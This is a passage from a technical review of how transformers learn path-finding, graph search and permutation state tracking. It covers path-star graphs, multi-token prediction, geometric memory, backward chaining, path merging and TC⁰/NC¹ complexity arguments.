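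Success depended heavily on the model. Mamba never learned from teacherless training, and the small transformer learned only the smallest graph, two arms of five nodes. Where networks failed, they scored zero, generally because they couldn't fit even the training data. Success on the smallest graph is also weak evidence of lookahead. Its eight edges can appear in only 40,320 orders, fewer than the number of training examples, and Bachmann and Nagarajan note that a network could in principle memorise the answer's location for each order, whatever the labels. A five-arm graph has 20 edges and about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, so memorisation can't explain GPT-2 Large's result.

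They also tried three-digit addition. Teacherless training reached a given accuracy with fewer examples than ordinary training, though writing the digits in reverse took even fewer. They conjecture that teacher forcing causes similar trouble in story-writing.

### Easier examples make the task learnable

These results left open whether a decoder-only transformer, which reads only from left to right, could learn the task from scratch with teacher forcing. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, shows that it can, at least on small graphs, and attributes the original failure to excess supervision. The input contains the previous node of the answer, so the model can look up the next one in the edge list.

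Frydenlund used small eight-layer transformers and generated new examples throughout training, 100 million in all. He used only as many labels as the graph had nodes, which shrinks the problem enormously. By his formula, a nine-node graph with two arms and a goal can take about 1.4 × 10^18 forms with 100 labels, but only 725,760 with nine. Ordinary training failed even so. He then tried a series of changes, each of which made the task learnable in at least some runs:

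- hiding or replacing some of the answer tokens in the input;
- training the network at each step to rank all the remaining nodes of the path in order;
- training on graphs whose arms branch, then testing on ordinary path-stars;
- choosing the goal from anywhere along the arm instead of always from its end;
- mixing arms of different lengths.

None of them worked well as he added arms or lengthened them, and he tested no more than five arms.

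Choosing the goal from anywhere along the arm is the most informative change, because it keeps teacher forcing and leaves the lookup available. The first step is the goal itself when the goal is next to the start, and the node before the goal when it is two steps away. The network can therefore learn to trace back one lookup at a time. In the hardness proposition's terms, it faces roughly l × |C| possibilities instead of |C|^l. So the cheat alone does not cause the failure. The network must also lack easier examples that teach parts of the solution, and the original data contain none because every goal is at full distance. Other researchers avoid that restriction by using star graphs as one of several training distributions.

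Some of the difficulty came from incidental choices. When Frydenlund went back to a fixed training set, 100 labels and a prompt with the goal after the edges, sampling the goal along the arm succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. He suggests that this is why the same idea had failed for Hu and colleagues. The order of the edges matters too. A left-to-right transformer can combine two edges only at the later one, so it needs different rules depending on which edge comes first. When Frydenlund kept each arm's edges in outward order but interleaved the arms, the model could learn the task with ordinary training. Keeping each arm's edges together would have made the task too easy, because the first step would always appear a fixed distance before the goal.

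He also questions whether the hard part is planning. In one experiment, the network had to write out the first and last node of every arm, in matched pairs, before giving its answer. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The failing networks identified the right first nodes and the right last nodes and could sort them, but couldn't match them correctly. Matching them requires following edges, but not choosing an arm. Frydenlund concludes that the task is difficult because it requires reconstructing an arm, so a model's failure on it is poor evidence about planning in general.

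Bachmann and Nagarajan's measurements still hold, since Frydenlund reproduced the failure, but their broader suggestion about next-token prediction looks much weaker. Frydenlund leaves open why the first step is so hard to learn on its own. One possible explanation involves parity, the problem of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, which is very hard for transformers to learn. Frydenlund reports that Hu and colleagues showed that parity can be written as a path-star task in which the network outputs only the first step. Intuitively, with two arms, each bit can determine whether the arms swap sides between one level and the next. Which arm reaches the goal then depends on whether the number of swaps is odd, so getting a single bit wrong reverses the answer.

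### Predicting several tokens at once

Frydenlund describes two designs meant to make the network's internal state carry information about the whole remaining path. Yin and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network to compress future tokens into a vector, then trained a language model to predict that vector before answering. Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one encoder to read forwards and another to read backwards. These extra components may not be essential. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, a baseline that predicted the path's nodes as an unordered set did nearly as well as their full method, although it started from a pretrained GPT-2.

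A simpler option is to add output heads to an ordinary transformer, so that at each position one head predicts the next token, another predicts the token after that, and so on. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained networks this way with the correct earlier tokens in the input, and used only the first head in testing. On graphs with two five-node arms, accuracy with ordinary training stayed at 50% however much data they used. Adding one head raised it to 100% with 500,000 examples.

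The second head has to predict a node without seeing the one before it, so looking up a single edge isn't enough. Huang and colleagues tested whether that was the only benefit by building a tree that branches at every node before the last, so the previous node never determines the next one. On this tree, ordinary training improved with more data and larger models, as expected if the cheat had been holding it back. Multi-token training was still better in most settings. It also raised accuracy from 10% to 87% on a logic problem that requires finding true-or-false values for seven variables that satisfy 45 conditions. On a number puzzle, the gain was much smaller, from 60% to 65%.

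They worked out a mechanism in a simplified two-layer transformer with two arms of three nodes. Their prompt has no separators and puts the goal before the start, so the earlier example becomes

5 2 7 3 3 9 7 5 9 7

The network finds the first step as follows:

1. In layer 1, each position attends to the position before it. The final 7 picks up the goal, 9. The 9 in the edge list picks up 3.
2. In layer 2, the final position now carries 9 and searches for a match. It finds the 9 in the edge list and reads the 3 stored there.

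This is a reversed induction circuit that retrieves the token before a match instead of the one after it. A learned penalty stops the final position from matching the adjacent copy of the goal.

Huang and colleagues prove that the extra head leads training to this solution. In their model, the head reads directly from layer 1, and its target is the goal, which is always in the second-to-last position. This trains layer 1 to attend one position back, after which layer 2 only has to learn to match labels. In ordinary training, layer 1 receives its gradient through layer 2, which at first averages over all positions equally. Because the goal occupies the second-to-last position, the correct first step is never there, so the gradient pushes layer 1 away from the position it needs to attend to.

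The proof covers a narrow case. Bachmann and Nagarajan had expected ordinary training to handle three-node arms easily, so the failure here may be partly due to how much Huang and colleagues simplified the network. The argument also relies on the goal coming just before the start in the prompt. With five-node arms, the second token ahead of the start is a node in the middle of the arm, so the same reasoning doesn't directly explain the 100% result. The circuit they construct also solves only the hard step, and after writing 3, it outputs 3 again instead of 9.

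For a more realistic test, they trained a standard eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms of five nodes. With three-token prediction, it was right on every new graph. With ordinary training, it reached 97% accuracy on the training set and 20% on new graphs. While producing the first step, the successful network attended strongly to the goal in layers 3 and 4, while the failing one attended mainly to the start. This is consistent with tracing back from the goal, but any network that solves the task has to read the goal. A better test of whether the network traces the path would be to change the activations that carry the middle nodes and check whether the first step changes.

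### Storing the graph in the weights

The prompt contained the graph in all these experiments. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) used a single fixed graph with thousands of arms and left the edge list out of the prompt. Some training examples consisted of one edge, so that the network would memorise the graph in its weights. In the others, the prompt was the last node of an arm and the answer was the path to it from the start. They trained the network on every edge but on the paths of only 75% of the arms, then tested it on the paths of the remaining arms.

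In this version, a 12-layer transformer and a Mamba network both predicted the first step on unseen paths, with accuracy as high as 100%, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. Guessing among 10,000 arms would be right 0.01% of the time. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also report accuracy far above chance for paths of up to ten steps. These results are surprising because this version seems as hard as the original task. The network can still look up every node after the first step, but the first step still seems to require tracing the path all the way back from the goal.

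They checked whether the later nodes had provided the missing guidance. GPT-2 Large had learned the nodes in reverse order under teacherless training, but these networks didn't. The networks also succeeded when the path examples trained them on the first step alone, a condition in which networks fail when the graph is in the prompt.

The explanation lies in how the networks stored the edges. The usual picture is associative memory, which works like a lookup table. Each node u has an arbitrary vector Φ(u), its embedding, and a matrix W records which nodes are neighbours. The network's score for v as a neighbour of u is

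score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W = Σ Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ over all edges (a, b)

If the embeddings are nearly orthogonal, the score is high only for pairs joined by an edge. Finding the first step from a distant goal then takes one lookup per edge in between, and the hardness argument applies.

In geometric memory, the embeddings themselves hold the structure of the graph. In the simplest form there is no separate table:

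score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Training arranges the embeddings so that nodes close together in the graph have similar vectors, even if no edge joins them. In the small example, nodes 3 and 9 might both have vectors near (1, 0), and nodes 5 and 2 might have vectors near (0, 1). With node 9 as the goal, node 3 scores about 1 and node 5 scores about 0, so the network chooses node 3. The comparison is no harder if the arm has ten steps, because the vectors for all its nodes still point in roughly the same direction.

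The trained embeddings fit this description. The first and last nodes of the same arm had more similar embeddings than nodes from different arms. The pattern appeared even in networks trained only on single edges, with no path examples. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues then trained such a network to give the first step, it briefly reached high accuracy on unseen arms before further training disrupted what it had memorised.

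Noroozizadeh and colleagues also froze the embeddings at their random starting values and trained the rest of the transformer. The network could still store edges in its other weights, but it could not move the embeddings of an arm's nodes closer together. It failed to learn the task after 50,000 passes through the data. We would expect this if success depends on geometry and if composing many associative lookups is hard to learn. They call the evidence preliminary. Freezing the embeddings may hinder training in other ways, and the test doesn't show how an intact network uses them. A more direct test would be to swap the embeddings of two goals in a trained network and see whether its first steps swap too.

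It isn't obvious why training produces geometry. In small networks with frozen embeddings, associative storage formed within two training steps, while the geometry took about a hundred. The geometry doesn't store the edges of graphs like these more compactly, and it appeared without the usual penalties that encourage simple solutions.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on the adjacency matrix A, which has a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 elsewhere. Each entry of A^l counts the l-step routes between two nodes. Raising A to a power raises its eigenvalues to the same power, so the largest soon dominate. If one eigenvalue is twice another, its tenth power is 1,024 times the other's. Embeddings built mainly from the leading eigenvectors therefore reflect closeness over many steps, even if the training data contain only single edges. In two-layer networks with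 no lookup table, training favoured these eigenvectors without any external pressure. Why deeper networks, which could use a table, also tend towards geometry remains open.

On the large graphs, the networks needed to see each edge in both directions, and those trained only on outward edges failed. When arms branched at every node, accuracy was still above chance, but it was much lower if the test paths came from parts of the graph that had no training paths.

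Even so, the experiment refutes the claim that finding the first step requires a chain of lookups. That claim depends on the network storing each edge separately and combining them when it answers. The network does have to connect the goal to the first step during the forward pass if the graph changes with every prompt, but if the graph is fixed, training can make that connection in advance and store it in the embeddings. The network still looks ahead, because it uses the goal to choose the first step, but it doesn't have to go through the nodes in between.

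A probe could easily fail to detect this difference. If all the nodes of an arm have similar embeddings, a probe may be able to decode the middle of the path from the goal's embedding alone, and a researcher could mistake that for evidence that the network had traced the path step by step.

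## Search: finding paths in trees and larger graphs

A network that has memorised a fixed graph can choose the first step of a path without tracing the rest. If every prompt contains a new graph, the network has to connect the start with the goal during the forward pass. In two experiments, one on trees and one on more general graphs, networks learned to find paths under these conditions, but they did not search by following one route and going back when they reached a dead end.

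### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann and colleagues used random binary trees with 16 nodes, in which each node has at most two children. The prompt listed the tree's edges, then a goal, then the root. The goal was always a leaf (a node without children). The network had to write the path from the root to the goal.

They argued that this takes several steps of reasoning in a single forward pass, because the network has to determine which child leads to the goal before it can output that child. Their formula gives about 2 × 10^20 possible labelled trees, and they trained on 150,000, so memorisation can't explain success on new trees. A six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters output the exact path for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

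Networks trained with teacher forcing had failed on path-star graphs, but these trees can branch at every level. Ordinary training probably worked here because each correct step leaves the same problem with a shorter path, so the training data contain many easy versions of the task.

To see what the network does, take a tree whose root A has children B and C. B has children D and E, C has one child G, and D has one child F. The goal is F, so the answer is A B D F. The network finds the first step like this:

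1. In layer 1, the attention head copies each parent to its child's position in the edge list, so F's position now holds the whole edge from D to F. The final position, which holds the current node A, picks up the goal F.
2. In layer 2, the final position finds the edge that ends at F and copies its parent, D.
3. In layer 3, it finds the edge that ends at D and copies B.
4. In layer 4, it finds the edge that ends at B and reaches A, the current node. The climb is over, and the network outputs B.

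Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. Each layer after the first performs the same reversed induction step that Huang and colleagues found on path-star graphs.

Linear probes support this account of layer 1. A probe for the edge at the child's position had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.11 before the layer and 1.00 after it. At the parent's position, the score after the layer was only 0.19, as expected when a network reads from left to right and the child comes after the parent.

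The evidence that the network climbs the tree comes from causal scrubbing. Swapping a head's output between trees that share the node it should supply preserved close to 100% of the network's performance on paths of up to five edges.

### When the layers run out

Six layers allow five upward steps, because layer 1 joins the edges. But a path in a 16-node tree can have up to 15 edges.

The network partly gets around this limit by climbing from several nodes at once. It uses the positions of tokens that carry no useful information, such as the commas in the edge list, as working memory. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. Each register token's climb starts from a node that depends mainly on the token's position in the prompt. Because the register tokens come before the goal, these climbs are a form of pre-caching that begins before the network has the information to tell which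 ones it will need.

If the climb from the goal covers nodes 5 to 8 of a long path, and a comma's climb covers nodes 2 to 5, the final position can join the two at node 5. A probe on the register tokens after layer 4 recovered the expected partial paths with an F1 score of 0.93. Swapping in register activations from another tree had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little at five edges, and a significant effect at greater distances.

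Even so, the partial paths didn't fully determine the network's answers on long paths. The last two layers also favour children of the current node that aren't leaves. In these layers, each edge raises its parent's score and lowers its child's, but the heads ignore edges that leave the current node. A child of the current node therefore loses no points for being a child, and it gains points if it has children of its own. Most other nodes with children gain and lose about equally, and leaves elsewhere only lose.

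This is a good guess when the path is long. A path of 12 edges uses 13 of the 16 nodes, which leaves three for side branches, so a child off the path is often a leaf.

On paths longer than five edges, backward chaining still described the heads in the first four layers, but not those in the last two. Swapping outputs in the last two layers that should have been interchangeable under the hypothesis made the network give wrong answers with high confidence. Brinkmann and colleagues then repeated the test but left intact whatever those layers read from the register tokens and the child positions. This recovered most of the performance at all path lengths. The result shows where the missing information is, but it is weaker evidence about how the network uses it. They analysed only prompts that listed the edges from the leaves up to the root, although the network was trained on shuffled lists.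 They report that other orders seem to produce similar mechanisms.

The task requires the network to connect the goal with the next step, but not to climb one level at a time. Doubling the reach at each round would work here as it would on a path-star graph. The task also doesn't require many layers if the network may write more. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, proved that training can teach a one-layer transformer to solve this kind of task by first writing the path from goal to root and then reversing it. One attention head finds the next node and another tracks which stage the network has reached. Their input already joins each parent to its child, a step for which Brinkmann's network used its first layer.

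### Lookahead and the balanced distribution

Moving from a node up to the root of a tree never involves a choice, and neither does tracing back along a path-star arm. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) remark in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that trees mostly don't require genuine search. In a general directed graph, a node can have several parents as well as several children, so a solver may take a wrong turn whether it searches forward or backward.

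Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used directed graphs without cycles. The network received a shuffled list of edges, a start and a goal, and had to output only the next node on a path between them. They measured the difficulty of each example by its lookahead:

L = min(|P|, max |S_i|)

Here |P| is the number of edges on the path from the start to the goal. The S_i are the paths from the start that share no other node with P, and the formula uses the longest of them.

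One of their examples has the edges 8→3, 3→6, 8→4, 4→1 and 2→3, with start 8 and goal 6. The path to the goal, 8→3→6, has two edges. The alternative, 8→4→1, also has two, so L = 2. If we delete the edge 4→1, the alternative has one edge and L falls to 1. The network could then rule out 4 as a dead end and choose 3 without finding the goal. The leaf check in Brinkmann's network is this kind of shortcut.

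Random graphs rarely require a high lookahead. In what Saparov and colleagues call the naive distribution, the nodes are ordered in a row, and each has one to four parents chosen at random from the nodes before it. Because these parents can be far back in the row, most paths are short, and separate routes tend to merge. A high lookahead requires a long path to the goal and an equally long alternative that never meets that path. Most examples have a lookahead of 1 or 2, and higher values become exponentially rarer. In graphs of 41 nodes, a lookahead above 6 almost never occurs.

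They therefore built a balanced distribution, in which every lookahead is equally common. Saparov and colleagues generate each graph as follows:

1. Choose L and make a chain of L edges from the start to the goal.
2. Attach other chains to the start, each with L or L + 1 edges, so that no wrong branch ends early.
3. Add a chain that leads into the start. Without it, the start would be the only node with no parent, which would give it away.
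4. Add further nodes with random numbers of parents and children, linking them more often to nodes that already have many links. Without these, every node would have at most one parent, and tracing back from the goal would again involve no choice.
5. Shuffle the labels.

The models were six-layer transformers with one head per layer, trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes per graph. Every token could attend to every other, so the order of the edges mattered less than it does for a left-to-right model. The table gives percentage accuracy on new examples. The last six columns show results for balanced graphs with the given lookahead.

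| Training graphs | Naive | Star | L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 12 | L = 14 | L = 16 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99 | 81 | 93 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Balanced, L up to 20 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, L up to 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

The network trained on naive graphs scored 99% on new graphs of the same kind, but at a lookahead of 5 it did little better than picking a branch at random. Its scores of about 50% at the highest lookaheads also reflect guessing, since a 41-node graph has room for only two branches of 20 edges.

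The network trained on star graphs learned more than one might expect, given how badly networks had done on these graphs elsewhere. In this experiment, though, the number and length of the arms varied, and Frydenlund had found that mixing lengths makes the task easier to learn. The network still scored only 65% on naive graphs, where nodes can have several parents.

The network trained on lookaheads up to 12 scored 99% at 13 and 96% at 14, then fell to 84% at 15 and 53% at 17. It had learned a method that worked only slightly beyond the lookaheads it was trained on.

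### Merging reachable sets

Saparov and colleagues propose that the network searches from every node at once. At each node's position, it stores the set of nodes reachable from that node. Each layer then merges this set with the one stored for a node at the set's boundary.

In a chain of nodes numbered 0 to 8, after layer 1, node 0 has node 1 in its set, node 1 has node 2, and so on. In layer 2, node 0 merges its set with node 1's and reaches node 2, while node 2 reaches node 4 in the same way. In layer 3, node 0 merges its set with node 2's and reaches node 4. In layer 4, it merges its set with node 4's and reaches node 8. The reach can double at every layer, so six layers could cover 32 edges, compared with five for Brinkmann's network, which climbs one edge at a time from the goal.

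To test this, they changed attention weights one at a time to see which ones affected the answer. For each important weight, they altered labels and positions in the input to learn what information it depended on. They then linked these results into a chain from input to output. They counted an example as explained if information about every node on the correct path reached the final token through an unbroken series of merges.

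In the network trained on all lookaheads, path merging explained between 92% and 99% of examples, depending on the lookahead. In a network with random weights, it explained at most 5%. This control shows that the method doesn't find path merging in every network, but a network that fails the task is a harder test. At a lookahead of 5, the network trained on naive graphs was right 26% of the time, yet the same analysis found path merging in 88% of examples. At a lookahead of 17, the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 was right 53% of the time, and the analysis attributed 87% of examples to path merging.

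So a high share of explained examples doesn't establish that merging produced the right answer. An example counts as explained if information about the path reached the final token, but the network can still choose the wrong branch. The quality of the merges distinguishes the networks better. At a lookahead of 5, 73% of merges in the network trained on all lookaheads joined the largest sets available, compared with 23% in the one trained on naive graphs.

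Even the best network often made smaller merges than it could have. Saparov and colleagues explain that training did not require larger ones, since the network had more layers than it needed. They think the smaller merges are also why the network trained up to 12 failed soon after 14. If every merge had joined the largest available sets, the network's reach would have extended to the next power of two.

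### Larger graphs and written-out search

The balanced distribution made the task learnable only for small graphs. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs with maximum sizes from 8 to 50 nodes, using 14 random initializations for each size. The share of runs that learned the task within 236 million examples fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. They then fixed the graph size at 31 nodes and varied the network from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters. Larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but network size had no clear relation to how much training the networks needed to get past it. The results were similar for left-to-right models and for graphs written as English sentences.

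They conclude that larger models won't learn to search robustly through standard training. Their experiments used four runs per size and models of at most 60 million parameters, so applying this conclusion to large language models is a long extrapolation.

Writing out intermediate steps should make the task much easier, because each forward pass then only has to choose the next move. In depth-first search, the network follows one branch until it can go no further, then returns to the last node with an unexplored child. A three-layer network learned this at every graph size that Saparov and colleagues tried, but it had more trouble as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples but no less computation overall. In another version they tested, the network first chose a visited node with an unexplored child, then identified the child. It chose nodes well but was poor at identifying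 unexplored children in large graphs.

The architecture doesn't prevent this. *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) gives a two-layer, two-head transformer that can carry out depth-first search on any simple directed graph. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a single layer would have to be very large. For graphs with N nodes, the product of its number of heads, vector length and precision has to grow as N², while N log N is enough with two layers. They also prove that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from suitably chosen data, under an idealised form of training.

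*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) suggests why networks struggle in practice. To decide whether to go back, a network has to check which of the current node's children it has already visited, and those visits may be scattered through a long record. If each lookup independently succeeds 99% of the time, 64 lookups all succeed only 53% of the time. On trees with one root and many leaves, accuracy fell roughly exponentially with the number of leaves, as this explanation predicts. Listing the visited children beside the current node fixed the problem. In harder search problems, networks that read the full record still learned a shortcut, relying on features of the history that tended to accompany the right action instead of checking the current situation.

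Saparov and colleagues suggest that looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, might search better. They can in principle repeat those layers as many times as a graph requires. But *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) finds that repeating them more times than in training may help only up to a point.

### Right answers without search

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) show how examples that are too hard can teach a shortcut in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. They trained two-layer transformers to identify which pairs of nodes in a random 20-node graph have a path between them. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs, but on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, they got almost none completely right.

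Lack of depth doesn't explain the failure. Ye and colleagues prove that, in a simplified transformer, L layers can handle distances of up to 3^L. Suppose each node has information about everything within r steps. Attention can match two nodes whose neighbourhoods overlap, which covers a distance of 2r, and copying the other node's neighbourhood adds another r, for a total of 3r. Two layers can therefore reach nine steps, the distance between the ends of a ten-node chain.

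The training graphs caused this problem. When two connected nodes are further apart than the network can reach, it can still lower its error by guessing that nodes with many edges are connected. If the data contains too many such pairs, training strengthens this rule rather than the correct algorithm. When Ye and colleagues trained only on graphs within the network's reach, it handled the two chains. Restricting the data to much shorter distances didn't work, because the simplified network then failed on longer ones. Brinkmann's network similarly used the leaf check on the trees whose paths were too long for it to climb.

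*Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) reports a different solution in two-layer transformers trained to find shortest paths on connected graphs of up to ten nodes, with new labels and a new edge order each time. The network found a shortest path in 99.42% of tests. Layer 1 seemed to give each edge a position in an abstract space, placing edges that are close in the graph close together. In layer 2, some heads attended to edges at the current node and others to edges at the goal. The network could then choose the available edge nearest the goal in that space. The researchers saw no sign of backward chaining or other standard step-by-step methods.

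Cohen and colleagues wrote this procedure as an ordinary program, and it got 99.32% right. Any two methods that score above 99% must agree on nearly every graph, so the matching accuracy is only weak evidence that the network uses this procedure. The attention patterns and the correlation between the network's edge vectors and the predicted positions are more specific evidence. If the account is right, the network built a small map from the prompt and used it to find the direction of the goal, much as the networks with geometric memory did for a graph stored in their weights.

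Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, also found that it matters whether a graph's nodes have simple coordinates. They trained networks on pairs of nodes from one fixed graph. In a grid whose edges all point right or up, one node can reach another exactly when neither of its coordinates is larger than the other node's, so a network that learns the coordinates only has to compare them. Larger networks did better on grids but showed no comparable improvement on graphs made of many separate chains, which have no such simple coordinates.

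### Does merging reachable sets count as search?

Computer scientists count breadth-first search as search, although it spreads out from the start in all directions and never commits to a route. Path merging is similar in that it works on graphs the network hasn't seen, it covers the wrong branches as well as the right one, and the network picks a step because that step leads to the goal. But path merging would build the same sets whatever the goal was. The network doesn't compare routes or abandon bad ones, and the computation resembles repeatedly multiplying a matrix of connections.

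It seems reasonable to call path merging a parallel form of search. The term fits backward chaining in a tree less well, because backward chaining follows the only chain leading up from the goal and has no alternatives to consider. It fits the network that Cohen and colleagues describe least well, because that network compares distances without following any route.

A method for detecting search inside a network might look for a single candidate node that changes from layer to layer, a record of nodes already visited, and a return to an earlier node after a dead end. It would miss path merging, because the information is spread over all the nodes' positions and grows at all of them at once. In Brinkmann's network, it would find one node after another at the final position, and might report a search even though there were no alternatives to choose between.

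The two kinds of search can occur together. Ma and Sojoudi describe a transformer that writes out a depth-first search and, before each move, checks in parallel which nodes it could reach within a fixed number of steps. With k ≥ 3 layers, the check extends 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is two steps for three layers and nine for six. A detector that uses only the written moves would record one branch at a time and miss the parallel check before each move.

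A better test for path merging would probe each node's position for the set of nodes reachable from that node, then intervene on that set. If the researcher adds the goal to the set for a child on a wrong branch, the network should choose that child. The test would also have to cover the reverse sets, which contain the nodes that can reach a given node, because Saparov and colleagues found that the network trained on all lookaheads seemed to work backwards from the goal, while the one trained on lookaheads up to 12 worked backwards in some layers and forwards in others.

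## State tracking: composing permutations

The graphs in the path-finding tasks stayed the same throughout the prompt. In state tracking, each event changes the state, and the network has to output the final state. In the shell game, for example, someone hides a ball under one of several cups, swaps pairs of cups and asks where the ball is. Most people would follow the ball from swap to swap, and the task seems to force a network to do the same.

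In the version researchers use, the network has to give the position of every cup. Suppose cups A, B and C stand in a row. Swapping the cups in places 1 and 2 gives BAC, and then swapping those in places 2 and 3 gives BCA. The same two swaps in the opposite order give CAB.

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. Three objects have six permutations, which together form S3, and five objects have 120, which form S5. Composing two permutations means carrying out one and then the other, and the result is always a single permutation. The result depends on the order of the permutations, as the cups show, but not on how they are grouped. If ab means "a, then b", then (ab)c = a(bc). This property, called associativity, makes it possible for a network to find the final arrangement without following the cups step by step.

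Permutations also have a parity. A given permutation can be built from swaps in many ways, but they all use an even number of swaps or all use an odd number. BCA is even, because two swaps produce it. To find the parity of a long sequence, we only have to count its odd permutations, in any order.

### The complexity argument

The strongest theoretical argument that a task demands something of a transformer concerns permutations of five objects. It comes from the study of circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, with a separate circuit for each input length n. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. Two classes of problem matter here:

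- **TC⁰** contains the problems that circuits can solve at a constant depth, however long the input. Their gates can read any number of inputs and test whether at least a given number of them are 1. The number of gates may grow only as fast as some fixed power of n.
- **NC¹** contains the problems that circuits can solve at a depth proportional to log n, using NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates.

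Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, because a circuit of logarithmic depth can do the counting that a TC⁰ gate does. The argument then runs as follows:

1. TC⁰ circuits can reproduce anything that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision computes.
2. Composing permutations of five objects is NC¹-complete, which means that a TC⁰ solution to it would give a TC⁰ solution to every problem in NC¹.
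3. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can compose five-object permutations correctly at every length.

David Barrington proved the completeness result in 1986 by using permutations to compute logic gates. The AND gate uses two permutations, p and q, for which pq and qp differ, and their inverses, p⁻¹ and q⁻¹, which undo them. The steps are p, q, p⁻¹ and q⁻¹, in that order, with p and p⁻¹ applied only if a bit x is 1, and q and q⁻¹ only if a bit y is 1. If either bit is 0, everything cancels and the objects end up where they began. If both are 1, the result is pqp⁻¹q⁻¹, which does not cancel, so the objects move only if x AND y is true.

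Building a whole circuit requires using this output as the input to another gate of the same kind. With five objects, p, q and pqp⁻¹q⁻¹ can each move all five around a single loop, so the construction can continue to any depth. With three objects, it works only once, because pqp⁻¹q⁻¹ is always a rotation and any two rotations give the same result in either order. Each level makes the sequence four times as long, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes a sequence of about n² permutations.

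Most complexity theorists expect TC⁰ and NC¹ to differ, but as of August 2026 nobody had proved it. AI systems settled many old problems in the field that autumn. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, describes OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems. The results he highlights include a proof of the unique games conjecture but no separation of TC⁰ from NC¹. In late November, Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) called Anthropic's proof of an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP the year's most important complexity result so far. The post adds that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which would be an odd remark if someone had just separated these two. The argument therefore still seems to rest on the unproved assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

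Its first step also depends on how one models a transformer. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) notes that such results are sensitive to the type of attention, the numerical precision, the position encoding and whether the model may write intermediate tokens. For example, if each attention head could read only one position, a transformer would belong to a weaker class that can't even compute parity.

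### Eight swaps in three layers

Even if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, the argument rules out only a network with a fixed number of layers that works at every length. A fixed-depth network may still handle every sequence it meets in practice, and a network whose depth grows with the logarithm of the length could handle sequences of any length. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu et al., 2022) gave a construction with logarithmic depth, which is a shortcut because the network needs far fewer layers than there are events. *The Illusion of State* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) drew attention to the five-object argument and showed that the same limit applies to state-space models such as Mamba, even though they are recurrent.

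The construction relies on associativity. Take five cups in the order ABCDE and eight swaps:

| Swap | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places swapped | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 1, 5 | 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| Cups afterwards | BACDE | BCADE | BCAED | CBAED | CBEAD | DBEAC | DEBAC | DEBCA |

Applying the swaps one at a time takes eight steps. The associative algorithm instead combines neighbouring swaps, then neighbouring pairs, then neighbouring groups of four. Each entry below shows what a group of swaps would do to cups that start in the order ABCDE.

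| Layer | Combined permutations |
|---|---|
| 1 | Swaps 1–2: BCADE; 3–4: BACED; 5–6: EBDCA; 7–8: ACBED |
| 2 | Swaps 1–4: CBAED; 5–8: EDBAC |
| 3 | Swaps 1–8: DEBCA |

In the last step, EDBAC is an instruction to take the cups from places 5, 4, 2, 1 and 3, in that order. Applying it to CBAED gives DEBCA, the same answer as before. The cups are never in the order EDBAC. The network computed the combined effect of the last four swaps without using the order the cups were in when those swaps began.

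Each layer doubles the number of permutations covered, much as path merging doubled a network's reach through a graph, so seven layers are enough for 100 permutations. The complexity argument therefore supports a claim about how many layers the network needs, but it doesn't show that the network must simulate the permutations step by step.

Function composition is associative, so grouping events can work in any system whose state changes by fixed rules. The network has to represent what a group of events would do from every possible starting state, which is harder in some systems than in others. It is easy for the five cups, because a five-item list can describe either an arrangement or a rearrangement.

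### Four candidate algorithms

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, investigated which method networks learn. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for S3 and another million for S5, and trained language models to give the arrangement after each permutation. Most of their experiments started from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, already trained on ordinary text.

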